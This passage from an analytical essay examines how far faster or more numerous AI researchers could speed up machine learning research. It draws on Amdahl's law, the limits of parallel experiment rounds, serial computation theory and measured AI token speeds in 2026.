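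A speedup of 3,000 would require the other 99 percent of the work to take almost no time. If 30 copies of each researcher, each 30 times as fast, divided that work perfectly, they would do it 900 times as fast. The total speedup would then be 1/(0.99/900 + 0.01/30), or about 700, which is still well above Newman's limit.

Greenblatt also asked what Newman's objection would imply for pure mathematics, on the simplifying assumption that it needs no computing power. He expected that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, running at 1,000 times human speed, would make mathematics advance more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematical research, like AI research, involves many different activities, but the copies could do all of them. If AI research would accelerate less, Greenblatt argued, the reason must be that experiments need computing power, and critics should argue from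 that directly.

Newman answered that speed and numbers help less when quality matters most. If AI systems choose experiments badly, having many very fast ones may be worth little, and people would still have to choose the experiments. Greenblatt agreed that this could happen but said such systems would not be superhuman AI researchers as *AI 2027* defines them. The objection might still apply to the superhuman coder, which only has to excel at engineering, or to the time needed to build a superhuman researcher.

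In a comment on the post, Newman agreed that the statements about Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. In a follow-up, Newman no longer expected the law to limit progress after each milestone. But a broader definition also makes a milestone harder to reach, so Newman suggested that this might take longer than the forecast allowed. The activities that AI does badly would then delay the superhuman researcher's arrival instead of slowing its research afterward.

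Lifland and Newman still disagreed about how uneven AI's abilities would be along the way. Lifland expected progress to be fairly even, partly because long coding projects are as vague and hard to check as other long tasks. Newman expected gaps to persist in work without clear measures of success, and found the largest speedups hard to believe, but conceded that the evidence against them wasn't strong. Newman also wanted someone to list everything that goes into a new model, including collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, because nobody could say how much of the work lay outside the usual cycle of experiments.

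Greenblatt was right about the definition, because a system that does everything the best researchers do, 30 times as fast, leaves no cognitive activity at its old speed. But the reply covers only thinking time. If some of Newman's ten activities consist of waiting for a training run, a faster researcher does not shorten them, and the limit of 100 applies again. Greenblatt recognizes this by demanding that critics argue from computing power. Newman's original arithmetic also applies unchanged while AI does only part of the research, as in 2026. Human code review at Anthropic, for example, had not sped up.

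Another commenter gave an example in which the same reasoning favors AI. Suppose 200 activities run in parallel, and humans would need one year for each of 199 of them and 100 years for the last. An AI that was half as good as humans at the 199, but 100 times as good at the last, would finish in two years instead of 100. This is correct, because the longest of the parallel activities is the critical path. Newman replied that human research does not depend on one very long serial task of that kind and asked which activity it could be, but nobody in the exchange named one.

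### When a faster activity replaces a slower one

Amdahl's formula also assumes that the laboratory does as much of each activity as before. *AI 2027* questioned this assumption. Suppose researchers spend half their time implementing experiments and AI does nothing to speed that up. Amdahl's law then limits the speedup to a factor of two, but *AI 2027* argued that progress could more than double if AI chose much better experiments.

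Suppose a team has to try ten ideas, on average, to find one that works. Each idea takes a day to choose and a day to implement, so success takes 20 days. If AI makes the choosing instantaneous, the team needs 10 days, and the speedup is two, as the law predicts. If AI also chooses so well that four ideas are enough, the team needs 4 days, and the speedup is five, because the team implements fewer ideas even though each still takes a day. The team must still implement the idea that works, which takes a day, so the speedup cannot exceed 20.

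Newman did not think this was enough to support the forecast. Research involves many more than two activities, and Newman thought a laboratory could not compensate for every slow one by doing more of another. Newman also expected AI to become skilled at implementing experiments well before it became skilled at choosing them, which Lifland doubted. So far AI has taken over coding faster than it has taken over research decisions, which fits Newman's prediction.

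The dispute is about how far the substitution goes. Greenblatt guessed that much better choices and flawless implementation could make a given amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful for experiments. Greenblatt extrapolated from the range among employees, thinking that the median one at an AI company was probably ten times worse at using computing power than the best. That is weak support for a factor of 100. But some substitution surely happens, so a serial fraction based on how researchers spend their time today will understate the limit on speedup. Substitution can't reduce work that the goal requires in a fixed amount, such as the final training run a laboratory must complete before it releases a new model.

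### Recovering f from a measured speedup

Guesses about f are unnecessary when someone has measured how much faster a job became. Amdahl's law says that 1/S = f + (1 − f)/n, which is the same as 1/n + f(1 − 1/n). Solving for f gives

f = (1/S − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)

This is the Karp–Flatt formula. Karp and Flatt proposed it in *Measuring parallel processor performance* as a new way to judge parallel computers, and tried it on benchmark results, including those of the Gordon Bell Award winners.

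Suppose eight workers finish a job four times as fast as one. Then the serial fraction f is (1/4 − 1/8)/(1 − 1/8) = 1/7, or about 14 percent, and the speedup could never exceed 7. If f is constant, 16 workers should reach a speedup of 5.1. If they reach only 4.6, the formula gives an f of 16.5 percent. The job has not changed, so the rise probably comes from something that grows with the size of the team, such as time spent on coordination.

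Teams of AI agents have such losses too. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of different sizes, with tasks assigned to the agents in advance to keep coordination simple. Larger teams were barely faster when the tasks were highly serial, and even when the tasks were highly parallel, the speedup stayed below the limit from Amdahl's law. An f calculated from those speedups would be too high because it would include the losses as well as the dependencies between tasks.

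The estimated serial fraction, f, can also be too low. On the A-to-H project, the speedup of 1.42 with two workers gives an f of 41 percent, although the limit with unlimited workers corresponds to 53 percent. Two workers had plenty to do in parallel, so their speedup doesn't show much about the chain of dependent activities that would limit twenty workers. When help speeds up certain activities instead of adding workers, n in the formula becomes the factor by which those activities accelerated, which also has to be measured.

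## Why one experiment must wait for another

The order in which a laboratory runs its experiments does not show which of them had to wait. Sometimes an experiment has to wait because the team needs information from an earlier one. Suppose a team wants to find the highest learning rate at which a model still trains properly. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's internal numbers, and training breaks down if it is too high. The team tries one rate, then a higher one if training works or a lower one if it breaks down. It could start the second run at any time, but until it has the first result, it doesn't know which rate to try.

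At other times the team is waiting for an input. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers requires a model that can already answer questions, which an earlier training run has to produce. The team can't begin until it has that model, even if it has planned the next step in every detail.

An experiment may also have to wait because the team is short of compute. Suppose the team wants to test two ways of ordering the training text, and each test occupies 1,000 chips for a week. The two tests take two weeks on 1,000 chips, but neither depends on the other, so with 2,000 chips the team could finish both in one week.

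An arrow belongs in the dependency graph only when one experiment must wait for information or an input from another. A shortage of chips, like the shortage of mechanics at DuPont, limits how many ready tasks can run at once, and adding chips relieves the shortage without changing the span. A planner who drew an arrow between the two tests of text order would get a span of two weeks and wrongly conclude that more chips couldn't help.

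Compute can sometimes remove a wait for information too. Suppose the twenty small runs in the A-to-H project compare twenty versions of the method, one of which is good enough. A team with enough chips for twenty large runs could start them all on day 7, when the code is ready, and have the result on day 17 instead of day 27. It would use 200 days of large runs instead of 10, because it would no longer be using the small and medium runs to choose which large run to start. A wait for an input is harder to remove, because the team can't produce a trained model by guessing. The team can at most practice on an older model and repeat the step when the new one is ready.

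### What guessing ahead can buy

Suppose the team has a million possible learning rates, and training works up to some threshold and fails above it. One run in the middle of the range rules out half the settings. Twenty such runs in sequence are enough to find the threshold, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Nine evenly spaced runs at once divide the range into ten parts, and their results show which part contains the threshold. In general, k runs at once shrink the range by a factor of k + 1, so the number of rounds is log(1,000,000)/log(k + 1), rounded up.

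| Runs per round | Rounds | Total runs | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 3.3 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 | 6.7 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 10 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 20 |

With 999 testers, the search is ten times as fast as with one and uses a hundred times as many runs. The speedup with k testers is about log₂(k + 1), so each doubling of k adds roughly one to it.

The same logarithm applies without an ordered range, when each experiment comes out yes or no and each answer leads to a different next experiment. To get through two steps at once, the team runs three experiments, the current one and both of its possible successors. Three steps take seven experiments, and d steps take 2^d − 1. Running 1,023 experiments at once therefore covers ten steps, although only ten of the results are on the path the research takes. A million experiments would cover about twenty steps,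 or only six if each experiment had ten possible outcomes that each led to a different successor.

A team that can predict its results does better by leaving out unlikely branches. Suppose the predicted outcome of each experiment has probability p, and the team runs only the experiments that would follow if every prediction came true. With k experiments, it advances an average of 1 + p + p² + … + p^(k−1) steps. For seven experiments and p = 0.9, the average is 5.2 steps, compared with three for the full tree. At p = 0.5, the average is just under two steps, so the full tree is better. The two plans perform equally well when p is about 0.69. The best plan is to run the k experiments that are most likely to be needed.

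Even with the best plan, the number of steps covered per round grows at most logarithmically with k, the number of prepared experiments. The average is at most log₂(k + 1)/H, where H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the average information in one result, in bits. The path can leave the prepared part of the tree at k + 1 places. Learning which one it takes gives at most log₂(k + 1) bits, and each step uses H of them. The limit is lowest at p = 0.5, where results are least predictable and H is 1. At p = 0.9, H is 0.47, so the limit is slightly more than twice as high. At p = 0.99 it is about twelve times as high, but the team then learns very little from each experiment.

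A better kind of test can cut the number of rounds from logarithmic to one. Suppose one bad document among a million in the training text causes a fault. The team numbers the documents in binary, which takes 20 digits, and starts 20 training runs at once. The first run leaves out every document whose first digit is 1, the second leaves out every document whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the fault disappears in a run, the bad document has a 1 in that place. The 20 results give the document's number after one round, with no more runs than a step-by-step search would use. This works only if a single document causes the fault and the fault appears reliably. The threshold search needed 999,999 runs to finish in one round because each of its tests could only show whether a setting was too high.

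### Problems that need few rounds

Computer scientists have studied how many rounds of queries various search problems need. An algorithm may make many queries in each round, but it has to choose them all before it sees any answer from that round. The number of rounds is called the algorithm's adaptivity.

Finding the best of many options takes few rounds of experiments. *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) studies how to find the k coins most likely to land heads among n coins whose chances are unknown. A laboratory that compares n training recipes using noisy small runs has much the same problem. Earlier methods that used the fewest possible tosses discarded a fixed share of the coins each round, so they needed a number of rounds proportional to log n. Agarwal and colleagues discard a growing share. As fewer coins remain, each can be tossed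 more times, which makes the estimates more accurate and makes it possible to discard a larger share in the next round.

Their algorithm needs log* n rounds, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. This is five for a million coins, and five is enough for any realistic n. They also proved, at least for constant k, that any algorithm with the optimal order of tosses needs a number of rounds at least proportional to log* n. With r rounds, the number of tosses per coin grows with the logarithm of n taken r times. For a million coins, that is about 20 in one round, 4.3 in two and 2.1 in three, apart from constant factors and a term for the required confidence. A laboratory short of time could therefore do everything in one round, using perhaps ten or twenty times as many runs.

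Using fewer rounds of experiments can require many more samples. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) studies a learner that must do well on k sources of data and chooses which sources to sample in each of r rounds. If some rule fits every source perfectly, the number of samples needed grows with k raised to a power proportional to 1/r. If that power were exactly 1/r, having 10,000 sources would multiply the number of samples by 10,000 with one round, 100 with two and 10 with four.

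A related problem is choosing a limited number of items from n when each added item is worth less the more one already has. Choosing datasets for a model is often like this. The usual greedy method adds the most useful item, measures again and adds the next, so it takes as many rounds as there are items to choose. It guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function*, found an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to a third of the best value in a number of rounds proportional to log n. They showed that no algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1/log n of the best value in fewer than about log n/log log n rounds, up to a constant factor.

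Ene and Nguyễn (2018), in *Submodular Maximization with Nearly-optimal Approximation and Adaptivity in Nearly-linear Time*, then came within any chosen ε of 63 percent, in a number of rounds proportional to (ln n)/ε². The last few percent take many rounds. According to *A polynomial lower bound on adaptive complexity of submodular maximization* (2020), an algorithm with r rounds must fall short of 63 percent by at least an amount proportional to 1/r, as long as r is below a third of log₂ n.

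### Problems where parallel queries help little

Other searches resemble finding the lowest point of a valley in fog. In convex optimization, the valley is a bowl in n dimensions, and each query returns the height and slope at one point. The obvious method, gradient descent, is to step downhill and measure again.

Nemirovski (1994), in *On Parallel Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization*, studied how much making K queries at once can reduce the number of rounds needed to minimize a convex function. For functions on an n-dimensional cube, with values between 0 and 1 and a required accuracy ε, making one query per round takes on the order of n·ln(1/ε) rounds. Making K queries per round still takes at least a constant times (n/ln(2Kn))^(1/3)·ln(1/ε) rounds. In a million dimensions, raising K from one to a million reduces this lower bound by only a fifth. But the bound is so far below the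 sequential figure that it doesn't rule out a very large speedup.

Nemirovski conjectured that the true minimum number of rounds is about n·ln(1/ε)/ln K, which would limit the speedup from K parallel queries to about ln K, or 14 for a million queries. The conjecture was still open when Diakonikolas and Guzmán published *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018). Nemirovski's bound covered only algorithms that make no random choices, while the 2018 paper also covers randomized algorithms and a wide range of shapes and degrees of smoothness. In most of these cases, if the number of dimensions is high enough, parallel queries reduce the number of rounds by at most a factor of about ln n. The exception is when the number of queries grows exponentially with the dimension, because an algorithm could then cover the whole space with a fine grid and pick the best point.

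Balkanski and Singer (2018) show in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* that the error of the best method shrinks in proportion to 1/√r over r rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. This is true even if the number of queries in each round can be as large as any fixed power of n, but the result covers only up to about n^(1/3) rounds. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (2019) extends the range to about √n rounds and shows that beyond it, parallel queries allow faster methods than gradient descent.

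The proofs construct a function whose parts an algorithm must discover in order. The function is the maximum of many sloping surfaces, each tilted in a different secret direction, and a query at any point reveals only the highest one. The later surfaces lie slightly lower, so a query reveals the next one only after the algorithm has moved down the earlier ones. In a space of many dimensions, a random guess is almost always nearly perpendicular to a secret direction. Even a huge batch of guesses will therefore miss the later surfaces, and the algorithm learns roughly one direction per round.

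Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped error surfaces, but *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for smooth surfaces of any shape. In high dimensions, finding a point where the slope is at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, even with polynomially many queries per round. Gradient descent already achieves this. In a fixed, small number of dimensions, a constant number of rounds suffices if each contains enough queries.

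Liu (2026), in *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization*, proves both kinds of result for functions that may have kinks and limited downward curvature. In sufficiently high dimensions, polynomially many parallel queries do not reduce the order of the number of rounds. On a line, the number of rounds is proportional to 1 + log(R)/log(P + 1), where P is the number of queries per round and R grows with the initial gap and the required accuracy. The search for a learning rate follows the same law. Parallel queries help on a line because they can divide it into intervals and rule out all but one, but this method fails when there are thousands of directions to choose from.

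### How far the theorems apply to research

Some of the assumptions behind these theorems fit research well. A laboratory launches runs in batches and can choose each batch using all earlier results. The theorems also allow unlimited computation between rounds, so any minimum number of rounds they establish holds even for infinitely fast thinkers, as long as queries are their only source of information.

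That last condition rarely holds. The proofs that many rounds are needed treat the function as a black box and construct the worst one possible. Researchers can look inside a model, borrow a theory, or predict a large run from several small ones, and nobody has designed their problems to mislead them. The minimums in these theorems therefore tend to be higher than the number of rounds research needs.

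The results on few rounds err in the other direction, by understating how much research must be done in sequence. Agarwal and colleagues assume a complete list of options at the start, no limit on tosses per round, and a known lower bound on the gap between the lowest-ranked winner and the best loser. A laboratory has limited compute and seldom knows the gap. More importantly, the best recipe may be missing from its list because no one will think of it until they see why the others failed. The theorem gives five rounds for picking the winner from a million listed recipes but does not cover the time needed to invent a better one.

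Even so, the theory suggests that extra copies would help most with tuning a few settings or choosing among known candidates. These tasks need few rounds, and a laboratory with enough experiment compute could do them quickly. Designing something with many interacting parts is more like the search in high dimensions. There is no theorem on how much of machine learning research is of each type.

### Computations that may be inherently serial

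A single experiment also contains a chain of computations, and some chains are much easier to shorten than others. Adding a million numbers one at a time takes nearly a million steps, but processors working in parallel can do it in 20 by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on. There appears to be no such shortcut for simulating a machine in which each state depends on the previous one.

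Complexity theory makes this difference precise, and *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) sets out the standard terms. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that one processor can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. NC is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomially many processors can solve in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of that size. Every problem in NC is also in P. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, but no one has proved it.

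The circuit value problem is to find the output of a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, given its input values. The obvious method evaluates each gate after the gates that feed it. The problem is P-complete, which means that it is in P and that a fast parallel method can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give one for every problem in P. No such method exists if P differs from NC, the class of problems that have fast parallel methods.

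Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many tasks in machine learning are inherently serial in this sense, and that AI systems need more sequential computation to do them, not just more parallel computation. Their theorems are narrower than the hypothesis. One shows that for certain artificial decision problems, any parallel rule for choosing actions can perform arbitrarily badly in the worst case. It depends on the unproved assumption that P and NC differ. (The paper calls the parallel class TC, which is another name for NC.)

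Another theorem concerns diffusion models, which produce an image or text by removing noise in many steps. If each step is in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems, then a well-trained diffusion model whose output has a fixed dimension can solve only problems in TC⁰, even though it takes many steps. The proof doesn't need the assumption about P and NC. But concluding that such a model cannot solve serial problems requires assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which nobody has proved.

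For mathematical reasoning, Liu and colleagues compare school word problems to arithmetic circuits and cite tests by other researchers in which longer chains of reasoning beat a majority vote among many short ones that used the same total number of words. They report trying and failing to prove a theorem about whether training has to be serial.

P-complete problems also allow more parallelism than the word "serial" suggests. A circuit is a dependency graph, and one with a million gates in 1,000 layers of 1,000 can run 1,000 times as fast on 1,000 processors. The theory describes how the hardest cases behave as problems grow, and typical cases may be easier. Approximate answers, which are often all that research needs, can also be easier. For example, one P-complete problem is to find the largest k such that a network contains a group in which everyone has at least k neighbors in the group.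 According to *Sub-polynomial parameterized complexity of $k$-core* (2026), finding an answer within a factor slightly below two is just as hard to parallelize, but allowing a factor slightly above two puts the problem in NC.

AI systems have recently proved several results about the difficulty of computation, but none of those described here settles whether P and NC differ. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as a central algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The result is that the permanent of a matrix, which is a polynomial in the matrix's entries, has no algebraic circuit of polynomial size. This concerns how many operations a computation needs, whereas P versus NC concerns how many must happen in sequence.

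The same is true of OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. This result concerns the total work in the dependency graph. The span was already known, since processors can compute all the entries of the product at the same time. A different result from 2026 did show that a problem is in NC. *Deterministic NC Quadratic Root Counting in Characteristic Two* (2026) cites a proof that parallel computers can quickly find a perfect matching, for example a way to pair every worker with a suitable job. Nobody had shown that problem to be P-complete, so the proof doesn't refute the conjecture.

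Decades without a resolution are now weaker evidence that a conjecture will remain open. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson admits he never expected proving that the matrix exponent exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. A proof about P and NC could come soon. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formal argument would fail if the proof showed the two classes to be equal.

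### Did the Transformer have to come when it did?

The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. Before it, the standard system for tasks such as translation consisted of two recurrent networks joined by attention, a mechanism that lets the model draw directly on any part of the text. A recurrent network reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates an internal state after each. The Transformer kept attention and removed the recurrence. As Liu and colleagues explain, a Transformer with 96 layers can read 32,768 tokens in 96 successive steps, while a recurrent network needs at least one step for each token.

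Recurrent networks came first, then attention, then the Transformer. Waiting for an input doesn't explain this order, since a Transformer contains neither a trained recurrent network nor anything that one produces. An engineer who had the design in 2010 could have written the code.

The need for information explains the wait better. Researchers had seen attention improve recurrent networks before anyone tried to do without the recurrence. Once they had seen it, a laboratory with many copies and enough chips could have guessed ahead by testing every combination of deletions in one round. A translation system with ten parts that a team might remove has only 1,024 combinations. But deleting the recurrence would probably have failed, because attention alone ignores the order of the words. The team would also have had to invent a way to mark each word's position, which no list of deletions would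 have included.

The dependency of attention on recurrent networks is weaker. Recurrent networks made the need for attention obvious, because they had to compress a whole sentence into one internal state. But looking up relevant parts of a text is a general idea that someone might have had without recurrent networks.

Compute may have mattered as well. The Transformer's main advantage is that it can use thousands of processors at once, which helped less when researchers had fewer of them. Researchers may therefore have spent some of the delay before 2017 waiting for chips, and that wait doesn't belong in the graph.

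A million researchers in 2014 would probably have found the Transformer sooner than 2017, though most likely after some version of attention. This is a guess, because the field developed only once. Reconstructed histories of machine learning improvements have the same weakness, because the date of an advance doesn't show what it had to wait for.

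## What faster thinking does that more copies cannot

Copies of a researcher can divide some thinking among themselves, but only a faster researcher can sooner finish thinking that can't be divided. How much time this saves depends on how much of a chain of dependent steps is thinking.

Suppose a chain consists of links, and each link has a thinking time h, measured at human speed, and an experiment time e. A researcher with thinking speed s does the thinking in h/s, while the experiment takes as long as before. Adding up the links gives

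duration = sum of (h/s + e) = H/s + E

where H is all the thinking time in the chain and E is all the experiment time. This is Amdahl's law with E/(H + E) as the share that faster thinking cannot shorten, so the duration never falls below E and the speedup never exceeds 1 + H/E.

### Which days each kind of help removes

In the A-to-H project, one worker at human speed takes 51 days and unlimited workers take 27. Of the 24 days saved, 19 come from doing the twenty small runs at the same time. The other 5 come from building the evaluation while somebody else designs and codes the method.

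If the unlimited workers think ten times as fast, design shrinks from 4 days to 0.4, coding from 3 to 0.3, the first analysis from 2 to 0.2 and the second from 1 to 0.1. The total falls from 27 days to 18. Instant thinking would save only one more day, because the runs take the other 17 (1 day for the small runs, 6 for the medium run and 10 for the large run).

| Thinking speed | One worker | Unlimited workers |
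|---|---|---|
| Human | 51 days | 27 days |
| Ten times human | 37.5 days | 18 days |
| Instant | 36 days | 17 days |

On this project, copies alone save more time than instant thinking alone. But the figures for one worker depend on the rule that every run occupies a worker from start to end. If a worker can instead start a run and do something else until it finishes, one worker at human speed needs 31 days. One who thinks ten times as fast needs 18, exactly as long as an unlimited number of equally fast workers. The faster worker can build the evaluation in half a day, during the day that the small runs are on the chips, so having only one worker causes no delay. The project still needs enough chips for twenty runs.

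### Thinking longer to run fewer experiments

The formula assumes that the number of steps in the chain is fixed, but choosing better experiments can remove some of them, as in the example of the team with ten ideas to try.

A project with twenty links in sequence, each needing one day of thinking and three days of experiment, takes 80 days. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast, and gives each experiment as much thought as before, finishes in 60.4 days. The researcher could instead spend the full day thinking between experiments and do 50 days' worth of thought in it. Each link would still take four days, so this plan is faster only if the extra thought removes at least five links. If it removes ten, the project takes 40 days.

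How much thinking is best depends on how quickly its returns diminish. Suppose that thinking x times as long before each experiment divides the number of links by x^a, where a is between 0 and 1. A link then lasts xh/s + e, and the whole chain is proportional to (xh/s + e)/x^a. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

xh/s = a·(xh/s + e)

The chain is therefore shortest when thinking takes up a share a of its duration, whatever the thinking speed. A researcher who starts thinking s times as fast should spend as many days thinking on each link as before, and so do s times as much thinking per link. This reduces both the number of links and the duration by a factor of s^a. The two policies compare as follows for a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a human.

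| Share of the chain spent thinking (a) | Speedup with the same links | Speedup with fewer links |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.48 |
| 25% | 1.32 | 2.66 |
| 50% | 1.96 | 7.07 |

The speedup soon reaches a limit if the number of links stays the same. If faster thinking also reduces the number of links, the speedup keeps growing with thinking speed, though slowly when a is small. Nobody has measured a, and the power law must fail eventually because no amount of thought can eliminate every experiment.

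There are good reasons to expect faster thinking to have a large effect. For example, numbering the documents in binary cut the search for a bad one from twenty rounds to one, and this only required someone to think of it. Much of ordinary research also consists of runs that more care would have avoided, because the code had a bug or an old log already contained the answer. With weeks of thought available for every run, a researcher could reread all the logs, derive what a theory predicts and rehearse the analysis on invented data before using any chips.

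Copies can also provide some of this. A hundred of them can each propose an experiment, and the laboratory can run the best one, but somebody has to recognize which is best. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* expects this to be difficult, because people acquire research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth doing, mostly by doing experiments. The commenter also tentatively thinks the returns to thinking longer between experiments are quite poor, which here means a small a.

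Some facts also seem to be learnable only by experiment. Another commenter in that discussion points out that researchers have published many ideas that looked promising on small tasks and budgets but did nothing, or did harm, when used at larger scale together with existing methods. Developers therefore test new methods close to the scale they care about. The commenter guesses this means within a factor of 100 of the final run's computing power, but has no inside knowledge of the companies. Nobody can yet calculate how a change will behave in a very large network without training one, and a researcher with fifty years to think might not be able to either.

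How much time thought can save probably depends on what the experiment is for. Careful thinking can often replace a run meant to find a bug or to choose among settings whose effects people roughly understand, but it usually can't replace one meant to test whether a gain survives at scale. In the A-to-H project, the medium and large runs, which are for questions about scale, take up 16 of the 17 days of experiments on the critical path. In the version where the medium run has an even chance of failing each time, the project takes 23 days on average with instant thinking. A researcher who always got the medium run right on the first attempt would reduce that to 17 days, with the large run still taking ten.

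### Why clock speed is the wrong measure

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains that one tick of an AI chip's clock completes no useful piece of thinking. The chip ticks about a billion times a second and synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times, but that ratio doesn't show that AI thinks at least ten million times as fast as people do. To produce a single token, a typical large language model passes its data through about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that have to happen in order. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, a multiplication that uses the hardware well takes about 100 microseconds, or roughly 100,000 ticks. Two hundred of them take 20 milliseconds, so the model writes about 50 tokens a second.

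The chip can work on many requests during the same 20 milliseconds. But tokens also form a chain, in which each new one depends on all the earlier ones, so the extra capacity lets a laboratory run more copies without making any of them faster. The chip's clock speed only indirectly determines how long each token takes.

The post treated 50 tokens a second as close to the fastest speed companies could offer, but they now offer far more. This may be possible because, by the post's own figures, an A100 can finish a small multiplication in 4.5 microseconds if most of its capacity stays idle. Two hundred of those take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. Running such hardware for speed makes it less efficient, which is probably one reason companies charge more for faster output.

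### How fast AI systems write in 2026

At ordinary speed, the best models still write about as fast as that post calculated. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures OpenAI's model at 45 to 49 tokens a second on its page *GPT-6 Astra*, depending on how much effort the user asks for. Its page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 55 to 69 for Anthropic's model. Both models came out in September 2026 and already have successors.

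Customers can pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation says Claude Fable 5.2 can run up to 2.5 times as fast with no change in quality, and OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists the same factor for GPT-5.6 Sol. A further tier, Ultrafast, makes GPT-6 Astra generate tokens up to eight times as fast as normal, according to Nvidia's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026). *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), an account of OpenAI's developer conference, lists Ultrafast at 300 tokens a second and six times the standard price.

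The fastest service so far runs an older model on unusual hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times its standard speed, on chips from Cerebras. According to Er's *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (2026), written for Cerebras, that is 11 times the speed of Claude Fable 5 and five times that of Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode.

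These prices show what a laboratory gives up for speed. Customers pay by the token, so an hour of GPT-6 Astra at eight times the speed and six times the price costs as much as 48 hours at standard speed. For the same money, a customer could run 48 ordinary copies, which together would write six times as much text. (Prices to customers may differ a lot from what OpenAI's own researchers cost it.)

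### Time lost to reasoning and tools

A model that writes quickly can still take a long time over a problem, because most of what it writes is reasoning before the answer. GPT-6 Astra starts its answer after about 3 seconds at its lowest effort and after 200 at its highest. At 45 tokens a second, it can write about 9,000 tokens of reasoning in 200 seconds. Artificial Analysis also reports that the model's average time per task in its main set of tests rises from 3.1 minutes at the lowest effort to 19.2 at the highest. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 was slower still, averaging 45 minutes per task and writing almost four times as many tokens as the median model.

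Agents also lose time waiting for tools, such as a search, a web page or a program they have to run. Harris describes Ultrafast as shortening the generation between tool calls, which does not speed up the calls themselves. At the same conference, OpenAI announced that tool calls through its programming interface would be a little over 30 percent faster, far less than the eightfold gain in writing speed. Agents are also slow at using ordinary computer programs with windows and menus. In simulated timings on a set of such tasks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives about 40 minutes per task for the new model and about 75 for its predecessor.

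The share of time a model spends writing rather than waiting for tools depends on the work. In Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6 Astra writes 5.3 times as many tokens at the highest effort as at the lowest and takes 6.2 times as long. If each run included a long, fixed wait for tools, the time would have grown by a smaller factor than the number of tokens. Writing therefore probably takes most of the time in these tests, unless the model also makes many more tool calls at high effort.

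### From tokens to a multiple of human speed

A comment under the post on clock speeds compares 50 tokens a second, which it takes to be about 20 words, with the one word a second of a person typing quickly. That makes the model 20 times as fast. But people think faster than they type, and they also go home in the evening. A fuller conversion needs five assumptions:

1. A token is three quarters of a word.
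2. A human researcher thinks at the pace of ordinary speech, about 2.5 words a second.
3. The AI works all 168 hours of the week and the human works 40.
4. At ordinary speed, the AI waits one second for tools for every four seconds it writes, and these waits do not shrink when it writes faster. The human's own waits for tools do not count.
5. A word of AI reasoning achieves as much as a word of human thought. The last row of the table replaces this with a pessimistic guess, that the AI needs ten times as many words and tool calls.

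| | Ordinary, 50 tokens/s | GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast, 300 tokens/s | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per second | 37.5 | 225 | 563 |
| Multiple of human pace | 15 | 90 | 225 |
| Working around the clock | 63 | 378 | 945 |
| With waits for tools | 50 | 151 | 199 |
| With ten times as many steps | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Under these assumptions, an AI system at ordinary speed thinks between 5 and 50 times as fast as a human researcher, averaged over the week, and the fastest service reaches 20 to 200 times. Assumption 5 matters most and has the least evidence. A researcher may reject a bad idea in a second without putting it into words, while a model may need to write a page to do the same. As writing gets faster, waiting for tools takes up a larger share of the time, so going from 300 tokens a second to 750 makes the model write 2.5 times as fast but raises its speed relative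 to a human researcher by only a third.

The table also doesn't measure the quality of the thinking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its capabilities index. If a person has to send work back and wait for another attempt, that adds steps to the chain and removes some of the speed advantage.

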